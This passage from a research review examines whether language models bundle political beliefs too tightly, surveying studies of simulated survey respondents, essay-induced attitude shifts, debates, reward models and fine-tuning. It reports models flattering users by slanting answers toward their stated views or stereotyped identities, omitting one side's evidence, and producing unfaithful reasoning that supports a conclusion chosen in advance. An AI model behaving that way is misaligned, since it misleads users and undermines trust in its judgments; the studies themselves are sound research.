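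A separate comparison suggests that more capable models are no better at this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They measured how much of the variation in answers each demographic trait explained. The frontier models exaggerated these links at least as much as the smaller Llama, and often more. In the most striking example, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. Real Americans mostly don't divide politically over banks, even though it is easy to imagine why conservatives would trust them and liberals would not.

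In the same study, Chen and colleagues compared the models' predictions of individuals' answers with a simple baseline, the most common answer to each question among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best tied with the baseline. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

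### Random answers and individual differences

Researchers can make the answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely answers more often, or by telling the model that real people don't always follow their party. Both methods can lower the correlation between issues, but mostly by making each simulated person less consistent.

Suppose people's stable opinions on climate and taxes correlate at 0.6, and each answer also contains some random noise. The reliability of a question is the correlation between a person's answers when researchers ask it twice. The correlation in the survey is then

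observed correlation = stable correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2).

If both reliabilities are 0.7, the survey will show a correlation of 0.42. If they fall to 0.35, it will show 0.21, even though the underlying opinions are just as closely connected. A simulation that exaggerates constraint can therefore produce the right correlation by adding enough noise.

Bang and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen on the policy survey. For the table below, they first adjusted the answers so that each party's totals matched real data, which by itself lowered the correlations. "Sharpened" means they then made each persona more likely to repeat its most probable answer. As before, 1 is the human level.

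| Type of persona | Reliability | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Demographic details only, sharpened | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Instruction to be diverse, sharpened | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| Stable individual deviations, sharpened | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The diversity instruction appears to solve the problem only when the personas answer less consistently than people do. When they are about as consistent as people, their opinions are again far too closely connected. Over ten days, 8.1% of real respondents' answers moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies, 14.9% to 18.1% of the personas' answers did, so a researcher who surveyed the personas twice would find changes of opinion that never happened.

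The last row shows the researchers' own method, which gives each persona lasting differences from its party. For example, a strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate and noticeably more liberal on banks. The researchers draw these differences at random, along with the persona's values and level of interest in politics. Personas who rarely follow politics differ from their party on most topics, while those who follow it closely do not differ at all. Sharpening then makes the answers consistent by raising each option's probability to a power (about 6.7 here) and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so a 60–40 preference becomes about 94–6.

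When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human reliability, theirs gave the most accurate correlations for both open models on all three surveys. The advantage was uncertain for Gemma on federal spending, where their method beat every alternative in only 76% of repeated subsamples. Details about hobbies and routines helped less than the political traits they replaced, and the error in the correlations was about 25% higher.

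The improvement comes from information the researchers supply, and it did not extend to topics the personas didn't cover. In one test, the personas included deviations from the party's position on climate, banks and infrastructure, but nothing on veterans' care or taxes. Correlations involving those two topics stayed at 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as the 1.55 for personas with no deviations. Within a topic, GPT-6.1-Sol generalized too far. It applied each deviation to every question on that topic, which made those answers about twice as correlated as real people's.

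### Personas without a party

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern without American party labels. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description included the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and their ratings of 21 personal values, such as helping others or following traditions, but did not mention party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as these personas about trust, immigration, climate and other subjects.

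Each call contained one persona and one question, so no answer could influence another. Suchecki and Florès measured how much variation in the answers the persona accounted for, relative to the variance of real people's answers to the same question.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the persona accounts for | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
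| Effective number of dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

Leaving out individual quirks would explain the low figures in the second row, but not the high ones in the first. A forecaster who knew the average answer for every profile and always gave it would score 0.192 in the first row, because the answers would vary only as much as the averages do, and zero in the second, because the persona would completely determine them. The models' scores in the first row were 2.4 and 3.2 times the forecaster's, so they also exaggerated the differences between profiles.

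Requiring models to choose one option could account for some of the exaggeration. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that picks the most likely answer for each person makes the groups look completely opposed. Noise in people's answers also limits how much of the human variance a persona can explain. But even if half of that variance were noise, the persona would explain only 38% of the rest, compared with about 70% of the variance in each model's answers.

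The effective number of dimensions summarises how closely the answers are connected. For 15 questions it is 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they all move together. In general,

effective dimensions = p / (1 + (p − 1) × average squared correlation).

The typical correlation between two questions, inferred from the table, was about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Some of the questions cover the same topic, such as three about trusting other people, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Bang and colleagues' ratios for unrelated issues.

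The models also relied on different parts of the persona from those that best predict real people's opinions. Among the Europeans, country was the best predictor of whether someone wanted the government to reduce income differences, accounting for 36% of what the persona could predict. How much the person valued equal treatment accounted for 14%. For GPT-5-mini, equal treatment accounted for 67%. In a smaller test with 1,000 personas, removing the three most influential attributes for each question reduced the variation the persona explained by about half.

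These results are relevant to Joshi's argument that a value leads to a policy position only in combination with beliefs about the facts. Many Europeans value equal treatment without wanting the government to redistribute income, perhaps because they think the government redistributes badly or already does enough. GPT-5-mini wrote as if valuing equal treatment nearly settled whether a person would support redistribution.

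Adding values to a persona may replace one stereotype with another. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) reports that personas based on values and identity matched human behaviour at least as well as fuller personas, with much less demographic bias. But Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that a model can rely too heavily on those values. In Bang and colleagues' tests, including values made the correlations slightly more accurate for Qwen but slightly less accurate for Gemma.

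### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers spend their careers working out how positions fit together. If models exaggerated only the connections between voters' casual opinions, their simulated philosophers should look realistic. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they studied, and asked them 100 questions on subjects from free will to capital punishment.

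The six largest principal components explained 28% to 34% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 22.4% for the philosophers. The difference is smaller than in the political surveys, and the human figure is less certain because the philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered. Correlations based on few answers tend to inflate the largest components, so the true difference may be larger.

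The models also exaggerated how strongly a philosopher's specialism predicts their views. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, the average gap was 69 points. However, most philosophers of religion do believe in God, and GPT-5.1 correctly reproduced this strong association.

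Shi and Haupt tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B by training it to prefer real philosophers' answers to the reverse of those answers. The overall distribution of its correlations became more realistic, but it gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 of the questions. Realistic correlations therefore don't rule out a loss of disagreement or random answers.

### Playing a person and judging a policy

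These studies are good evidence that models portray people as more ideologically uniform than they are. The pattern appears in American and European surveys, across several companies' models, and even when each question is asked in a separate context. But this is an error about what other people believe. A journalist might wrongly think that almost every opponent of gun control also opposes action on climate change, and still assess the advantages and disadvantages of a gun law fairly.

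The task may also encourage caricature. A prompt that calls someone a strong Republican implies that party matters, so the model may give the most recognisably Republican answer. Bang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models described the range of opinion in a group better than they simulated its members. So a model may have more accurate information about Republicans than its simulated answers suggest.

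When researchers don't assign a party, models can give quite different combinations of answers than when they simulate partisans. In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey, Claude and Grok took strongly Republican positions on guns and strongly Democratic ones on healthcare, although the prompt did ask them to pretend to be voters. This combination would be surprising if the models' own positions followed the same pattern as those of their simulated partisans.

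Researchers also seldom ask simulated respondents what a policy would cost or whether it would work, so silicon samples, like other opinion surveys, provide little evidence about belief overkill itself. The results are consistent with one possible cause, that models learn from their training text which claims usually appear together. A model needs some associations of this kind to infer a person's view of banks from their party. The surveys don't show whether these associations also affect the model's judgment when it answers as an assistant. Experiments in which a model is given a persona and then evaluates evidence come closer to testing this, but the model is still playing a role. A version of Baron's experiment for language models would avoid this problem because it needs no persona.

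## Experiments that commit a model to one side

To test whether one judgment affects another, an experimenter has to change the first and then measure the second. Researchers have done this with language models by having them write an essay, read arguments, take a side in a debate, or answer political questions after being shown fixed answers to others.

Two other effects can produce similar results. One is sycophancy, in which the model shifts its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. The other is a context effect, in which the model's next words tend to match the text already in its context, whoever wrote it. A context effect can still be coherence pressure, because it can make the model's judgments more consistent with one another without new evidence. But if it fully explained the results, the model's own commitment to a side would have no additional effect.

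### Writing an essay, then giving a rating

People who write in favour of something they oppose often come to like it better, mainly when they believe they chose to write. *Kernels of Selfhood* tested whether GPT-4o would do the same after writing about Vladimir Putin.

In the first study, Steven Lehr and colleagues collected 50 essays favourable to Putin, 50 hostile to him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, they told GPT-4o that an unrelated task came next, and asked it to ignore the essay and draw on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. GPT-4o then rated Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his handling of the economy and his vision, each on a seven-point scale.

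On a combined scale with a standard deviation of 1, the average rating was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after an essay on statistics and −1.03 after a hostile one. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within the groups, was 3.8 for favourable against hostile essays. Experiments on people don't produce effects that large. But repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than different people do, and a smaller spread makes d larger for the same shift in ratings.

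The second study used 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of the runs, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, as in the first study, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of one kind of essay and that the other would be more useful. Dissonance studies commonly use this method because people usually comply and still feel that they decided for themselves.

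| Essay | Rating when ordered to write | Rating when told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Neutral | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Hostile | −0.913 | −1.081 |

GPT-4o's attitudes after writing favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three-quarters of the movement happened without any choice. People who have no choice usually change their attitudes little or not at all. Lehr and colleagues accept that a context effect may explain this part. They base their case for something more humanlike on the remainder, which was about equally large in both directions. Compared with the neutral essays, being offered a choice increased the shift by 0.29 after favourable essays and 0.27 after hostile ones. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Allowing for these ratings hardly changed the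 result, so the effect of choice didn't come just from GPT-4o writing more convincing essays.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that dissonance requires a model to distinguish its own text from the user's. They repeated the first study three times, and in half the conditions the essay came from the user's message. Ratings of Putin still followed the essay in the chat interface, through the API, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message that labeled who wrote what.

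So the main effect doesn't depend on the model having written the essay. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study's comparison between a free choice and an order. They respond to that result by arguing that small wording changes often have large, unintuitive effects on models, and that Lehr's team had not shown this change to be any different.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and had never suggested that it was sentient. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence in the critique. The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to combine the two manipulations in one experiment, where GPT-4o is either offered a choice or given an order, and either GPT-4o or the user supplies the essay. Authorship would matter after all if being offered a choice had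 an effect only when GPT-4o wrote the essay itself.

A text predictor could also show the choice effect without having anything like a self. In human writing, people who volunteer to praise a politician usually admire him more than people who praise him under orders. A model that has learned this pattern would give a higher rating after a voluntary essay, because such a text would normally continue that way. Sycophancy explains the difference less well, since both sets of instructions revealed which essay the researchers wanted.

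For belief overkill, the four separate scales are more interesting than the question of selfhood. Cronbach's alpha for the four ratings was 0.84 in the first study, so a run that rated Putin's leadership higher usually rated his economic record higher too. However, GPT-4o was free to cover the economy in its essay, so it may have repeated what it had written. The correlation would be good evidence of coherence pressure across unrelated considerations if the essays had discussed only foreign policy.

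One search of arXiv in early December 2026 found no direct replication of the Putin experiment on another model. The closest study is *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, in which Gemma 2 played characters in three classic experiments. In one, a character rated consumer products such as an air fryer, chose between two it had rated about equally, and rated them again. People in the original study raised their rating of the chosen product by 0.86 points on an eight-point scale. Gemma 2 on its own raised it by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.14, and showed no attitude change in the other experiments either.

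The researchers also built versions that reasoned through steps based on a psychological theory, such as looking for a conflict between attitudes and behaviour and then resolving it. These versions reproduced the human results, with an increase of 1.18 for the one based on cognitive dissonance, but this isn't independent evidence because the team adjusted the simulations until they matched. The result for the unaided model is more informative, and it fits the view of Cummins and colleagues fairly well. Choosing an air fryer adds far less one-sided text to the context than writing an essay on Putin's achievements. However, the two experiments used different models and subjects, and Gemma 2 was describing a fictional character's ratings.

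### Reading arguments

Experiments in which a model only reads arguments are also relevant if an essay supplied by the user is enough to move its ratings. In *MillStone*, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov used 107 disputed issues, with 517 arguments for and 498 against, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They asked models to choose between two neutrally worded positions with no arguments in the context, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, or with equal numbers for each. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues that divided the first five most.

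The shifts could be large. When asked whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly if it was given no arguments. After reading arguments for removal it favoured removal every time, and after reading arguments against it opposed removal 97% of the time. The forced choice exaggerates such shifts, because a model with only a slight preference may pick the same option in every run. Even so, most of these arguments were probably in the model's training data, so reading them again gave it little new reason to change its answer.

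One-sided text could have a strong effect that a single opposing argument largely undid. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it judged the law's effects to be negative every time. When it read one favourable argument and three unfavourable ones, it did so 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, one dissenting argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. Llama can't have been following the majority of the arguments, because three of the four still opposed the law. It may already have leaned towards a favourable view, so that one supporting argument in the context was enough to produce a favourable answer.

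*MillStone* combines these shifts into an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100, and all nine models scored below 11. A model can score low even if its answers often shift, because a shift counts only if it changes the model's most common answer. A fall in support from 95% to 55% therefore doesn't raise the score. Arguments for a position the model already holds can't raise it either.

Without arguments to read, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position 83% of the time on gun control, 77% on American socialism and 74% on reparations for slavery. These refusals disappeared when Triedman and Shmatikov supplied arguments, even in equal numbers for each side. Balanced arguments give no reason to favour either side, so something else must have caused the change. Perhaps the model treats a question that comes with documents as a reading exercise rather than a request for its political opinions. Adding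 background material to a test of belief overkill could therefore change whether the model answers, as well as what it answers.

Sycophancy is less likely here than in many similar experiments, because the prompts were neutral and the arguments came from a reference work. A plain context effect explains the results as well as persuasion does. The experiment records only the model's overall stance, so it can't show whether arguments about one consideration changed the model's judgment of another.

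In a smaller study, *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote three to seven single-sentence arguments for one side of each of 30 historical, political and religious questions. Some prompts listed the arguments. Others added something like a commitment by presenting them as a conversation in which the model had supposedly agreed with each one in turn. The table shows how many of the 30 questions each model usually answered with "I agree", taking the arguments' side.

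| Model | No arguments (%) | Listed arguments (%) | Arguments it had supposedly accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 40 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 57 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The arguments influenced every model, but the supposed agreement made no consistent difference. Averaged over the five models, the agreement raised the figure from 34% to 37%. When the questions called for "yes" or "no" instead, it lowered the figure from 39% to 29%. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a first-person question works best with a first-person record of agreement, and an impersonal question with an impersonal list. That may be right, but a general tendency to stay consistent with earlier statements should have appeared with both kinds of question.

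To rule out sycophancy, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for a different question, and agreement usually fell. But the replacement also removed evidence of the user's opinion. Five arguments against a religious practice suggest that the user dislikes it, while five arguments about an unrelated war don't. Agreement should therefore fall whether the model is responding to the arguments or to the user. In a few settings, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B agreed just as often after reading arguments about a different question in the same category, so the arguments' content can't have mattered much there.

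In *Echoes of Agreement*, Avneet Kaur gave four models arguments about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, either together with the question or after the model had already answered. Arguments against a statement moved all four models more when they had already answered, the opposite of what we would expect if models stick to what they have said. The average shift, on a scale from −2 to 2, was between 0.48 and 0.84 when the argument came with the question, and between 0.96 and 1.44 when it came after the model's answer. For supporting arguments there was no clear difference.

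Sycophancy fits this result better than commitment does. A user who replies with a counterargument seems to disagree, and the model gives in. So the model's earlier opinion may affect its next answer less than the user's apparent displeasure does.

### When the user has an opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured sycophancy directly and recorded whether answers ignored trade-offs. They created 450 fictional news items about American policy, each with some evidence for the left and some for the right. One reported that stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Thirteen models commented on each item in up to 200 words.

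In some conditions, the model also received a description of the user, based on one of nine groups in a Pew Research Center study of American voters. In others, it received a first-person passage arguing for one side. Three models, two of them from the same thirteen, then judged each answer. They marked an answer for structural bias if it ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one, and for selection bias if it left out one side's facts or arguments.

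| What the model knew about the user | Ignored trade-offs (%) | Left out one side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 9 |
| Political identity | 30 | 20 |
| Stated opinion | 38 | 28 |
| Both | 49 | 39 |

The first column is the closest these experiments come to measuring belief overkill in written answers. Sycophancy evidently accounts for much of it, since the rate roughly doubled when the user stated an opinion. But sycophancy can't account for the 18% of answers that ignored trade-offs when the prompt included no information about the user. Some of those may have left out trade-offs because the model was instructed to give an opinion in a small space.

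The stated opinions were also arguments that drew on the evidence in the news item, so a context effect could explain the increase in the third row just as well as sycophancy can. It explains the second row less easily, because the context there contained no argument. The model had to guess what someone of that political type would think and then lean that way, and this alone produced more than half of the increase.

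The more a model responded to users' stated opinions, the less it tended to respond to their identities, with a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models. Llama 3.3 70B moved a long way toward stated opinions and much less toward identities. Kimi K2.5 did the reverse, and even tended to move away from stated opinions. When the prompt described a user as a committed conservative but the user argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's answer still moved 6.9 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10.

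Kimi seems to have given the stereotype more weight than the user's own words. This wasn't flattery, since the user had just said the opposite. The surveys with simulated voters showed that models link party and opinion too tightly when they play a role. Here the same kind of link affected the model's answers as an assistant, although it still took a description of someone else to trigger it.

These figures depend on the judges, whose political ratings correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers. At that level, the judges and people could still disagree about many individual answers. GPT-4.1 also wrote the news items and the users' opinions, so real conversations may look different.

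### Taking a side in a debate

Debates commit a model to a side more firmly than essays do, because the model has to defend that side against an opponent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, as if placing a bet.

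Prasad and Nguyen had models debate each other and estimate their own chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. Differences in ability can't explain this, because confidence also rose when a model debated an identical copy of itself, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the models were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

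Some of the rise may come from the timing of the bets. Each model bet after writing its latest speech but before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so its own case was always the more complete one. A careful debater would allow for the missing reply, but people don't do this very well either. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

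A context effect is a good explanation for the excess confidence, because each model's latest speech argued that its side was right. Sycophancy doesn't explain it well, since no user favoured either side. The instruction to act as a debater could also contribute, if the model reports the confidence a determined debater would have. Asking a fresh copy of the model to read the transcript and predict the winner would separate these possibilities. If the fresh copy put the chances near 50%, the excess confidence would have to come from having been assigned a side.

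A model could in principle be confident of winning an argument for a policy without believing in the policy, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case while privately doubting the client. To tell whether a model's belief has changed, researchers need to know what it thought beforehand.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, did measure this. They asked four models 300 questions without a settled answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question. Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge, whom the researchers described as likely to disagree with it. For a dilemma on which the model had put duty above retribution, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

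The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer when they had a description of the judge, but rarely switched without one. Choosing a side to please an audience is sycophancy in a sense, but a sensible advocate would do the same. The switching also shows that a model can argue for a position it did not previously favour.

The models won more often when they defended their original answers, but this may reflect the judge's views rather than better arguments. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and did not play the person described. When both debaters spoke at the same time, it chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its decisions, regardless of which model argued for it. If it shared most of the debaters' moral views, a model that defended its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. Carro and colleagues also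 had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without telling it what the models believed. It usually found the arguments a model made against its own view clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues used the answers the models gave before the debates to predict how well they would argue. Asking the same 145 questions again after the debates, in the same context and in a fresh one, would show whether arguing had changed the answers. This would be a demanding test, because the researchers had already removed the questions on which any model's answers varied.

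Models don't always keep the positions researchers assign them. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* had models talk to one another as liberal or conservative characters, and many conversations ended with a change of opinion that nothing in the setup justified. These changes were far more common with conservative characters, and for most models they could happen after only a few messages. If commitment were the main influence, the characters should have kept their original opinions.

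### From one issue to others

None of these experiments tests for spillover, in which a position on one issue affects positions on others. Spillover is the closest counterpart to Baron's finding that people's views on marriage influenced how they judged a candidate's tax policy.

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested for coherence pressure with 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. Before each one, the model saw a few other political questions with the answers already filled in, either all left-wing or all right-wing. These answered questions covered up to nine topics, including abortion, guns, immigration, the death penalty and health care. The researchers worded each answered question in two opposite ways and mixed the versions at random, so that "yes" was not always the left-wing answer.

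Four such examples shifted most models' answers, mainly on economic questions, and the shift grew steadily as the number of examples increased from one to nine. Direct instructions worked less well. When the researchers put the political position in the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, most models hardly changed, even if the prompt listed a position on every topic.

The researchers then reversed the 200 test questions, so that "yes" now meant less freedom. A model that had adopted a political outlook should have reversed its answers as well. Gemma 2 2B and two small versions of GPT-5 did so. Most of the others shifted their answers further than before, but in the wrong direction, giving answers that suited the right after left-wing examples and vice versa.

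Bianchi and colleagues suspect that models had seen similar questionnaires in training, or that training made them more guarded when asked directly about liberal views. The examples might also have changed how readily a model said yes to questions phrased a certain way, which would look like a political shift on one set of questions and the opposite shift on the reversed set. Whatever the cause, the original result for these models is not good evidence of spillover.

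In a final experiment the researchers mixed both kinds of test question, so that a habit of saying yes would mostly cancel out, and repeated everything in six languages. The two GPT-5 models still moved in the expected direction on both economic and personal freedom. Most of the others moved only a little, mainly on personal freedom, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English.

There is reasonable evidence of spillover in two models, but it may have been mostly between related topics. Three of the nine example topics (taxes on fossil fuel companies, school funding and health care) were partly economic. If each prompt uses four different topics picked at random, about 88% of prompts will include at least one of these three. A model that favours other government spending after an example supporting universal public health care is generalising from a closely related question. A stricter test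 would give examples only on abortion, marriage and the death penalty, and then ask only about taxes and trade.

The design also gives the model a good reason to generalise. The filled-in answers look like those of a particular person, and nobody told the model that they were its own, so the obvious task is to continue as that person would. The examples then work much like a persona prompt, and neither commitment nor a wish to please the user is needed to explain the result.

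Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, avoids this problem because the examples are no longer in the context when the researcher asks the test question. In *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Kai Chen, Zihao He and colleagues fine-tuned models to give politically slanted answers on one topic and found that the models' answers on unrelated topics shifted in the same direction. This shift can't come from examples in the context or from agreement with the user, who has expressed no opinion. Most likely, the models had already learned which opinions go together, so training them on one shifted the others too.

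This evidence is old for this field and comes from models that developers have long since replaced. It also covers positions but not the reasons behind them, so it is evidence of constraint.

### From a verdict to the evidence

The most direct test for belief overkill is to have a model reach a verdict and see whether doing so changes how it assesses the evidence.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, ran part of such a test with six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one section that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. The model rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 at the end and, in half the conditions, also after the first section. The researchers ran 720 trials each with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, to roughly match the 715 final judgments from 120 people, many of them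 judges or lawyers, in an earlier experiment with the same cases.

The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's final ratings, and so did the request for an early rating. Both effects were weaker in GPT-5.2. A context effect might explain them, because an early rating becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the final one. Since nobody in the prompt had an opinion about the defendant, sycophancy doesn't explain them.

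However, giving an early verdict doesn't necessarily make a judge stick to it. In the earlier research on people, rating the first item made them judge the second more extremely, so something good seemed even better if they had just rated something bad. People who rate a defendant after reading the incriminating section might therefore move further toward innocence when they read the rest, which is almost the opposite of coherence pressure. GPT-4o's pattern differed from the human one, but the model answered the same question both times, so its ratings don't show whether deciding that the defendant was guilty made it see a witness as less reliable.

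The libel case that Simon and colleagues gave to students would suit that question better, because it asks about six separate points. An experimenter could randomly assign a model a verdict to argue for, then ask in the same context whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. To check whether the text's presence in the context is enough to change the answer, the experimenter could give another copy of the model the same text and attribute it to a third person. As a comparison for sycophancy, the experimenter could say that the user prefers one verdict, without giving any arguments.

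In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Saloni Dash and colleagues assigned models a political identity instead of a verdict, then had them judge scientific data on gun control. The models were more likely to read the data correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. This result resembles belief overkill more closely than opinion survey results do, because the task has a correct answer and the models' errors favored their assigned side. But the models were again playing a role, and a model that plays a partisan accurately should make the mistakes a partisan would make.

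In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar without personas or politics. They asked models pairs of factual questions in separate contexts, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave plausible reasoning each time. Sycophancy and one-sided text in the context are unlikely causes, because the questions contained no opinion to agree with and no earlier answer to match. The models seem to have leaned toward an answer first and then produced reasons that fitted it. If they do the same with policy questions, the considerations in a reply may all agree because the model selected them to support a conclusion it was already going to give.

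## Comparisons of models before and after human-feedback training

If models pick considerations to suit a conclusion, they may have learned to do so from ordinary text or during post-training. Comparing a base model with the chatbot its developers made from it is the obvious way to find out. Researchers have made this comparison several times, mostly to measure political lean and consistency across issues. They have seldom used it to examine the reasons within an answer.

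### How human feedback could affect consistency

Researchers call the second model in RLHF, which predicts people's ratings, a reward model. Developers balance its scores against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average reward − β × distance from the starting model,

where the distance is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the best possible result, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

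Suppose a model is equally likely to give the liberal or the conservative answer to every question in a survey, and the reward model scores the liberal answer higher by 1.4β each time. After training, the odds of a liberal answer would be e^1.4 to 1, or about 4 to 1, so the model would give liberal answers 80% of the time. Its response variance would fall from 1.00 to 0.64, which is close to the figure for strong partisans, even though training would not have connected any issue to any other.

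If raters reward confident, tidy answers, a model could learn to leave out drawbacks whichever side it is on, which would increase belief overkill without changing its lean. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular sets of preference data and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length and tone. Raters' preferences about style may therefore influence a model more than their politics do, but this doesn't show that they prefer confidence in particular. To test that, researchers could write four versions of an answer about a policy, confident or hesitant and with or without the policy's main drawback, then have people and reward models rate them.

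Feedback could just as well reward balance. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people rated balanced answers almost as highly as answers that took their own side. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites another user study in which people preferred more neutral answers. Raters who work for AI companies follow company instructions, so neither result shows what they have rewarded in practice.

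### Political lean in reward models

Reward models can have a political lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

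The researchers then trained reward models on truthfulness alone. They started from base models of three sizes and used four sets of true and false statements, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the small amount of openly political material from these sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements.

Wording could explain the result for one of the datasets, a collection of obvious facts written by AI, because a simple model based only on short sequences of words also leaned left. Wording did not explain the results for the other three. Perhaps the base models had already learned to associate left-leaning statements with accurate ones. Some left-leaning statements on climate change may also be closer to the scientific evidence, but that explanation is less convincing for labour unions, the topic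 on which the models trained on truthfulness leaned left most strongly.

On taxes, both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning statements higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to favour different sides on different topics, so a biased reward model need not produce a consistent ideology. Fulay and colleagues scored single statements, so their results can't show whether a reward model scores an argument higher when its drawbacks are left out.

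### The shift in political lean

Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on human feedback often expressed left-leaning views, for example on gun rights. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made a much broader comparison, putting 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models. The base models' answers were most similar to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberals, the well educated and the wealthy. Tuning doesn't always cause this shift, since a tuned model from AI21 Labs gave answers much like those of the base models.

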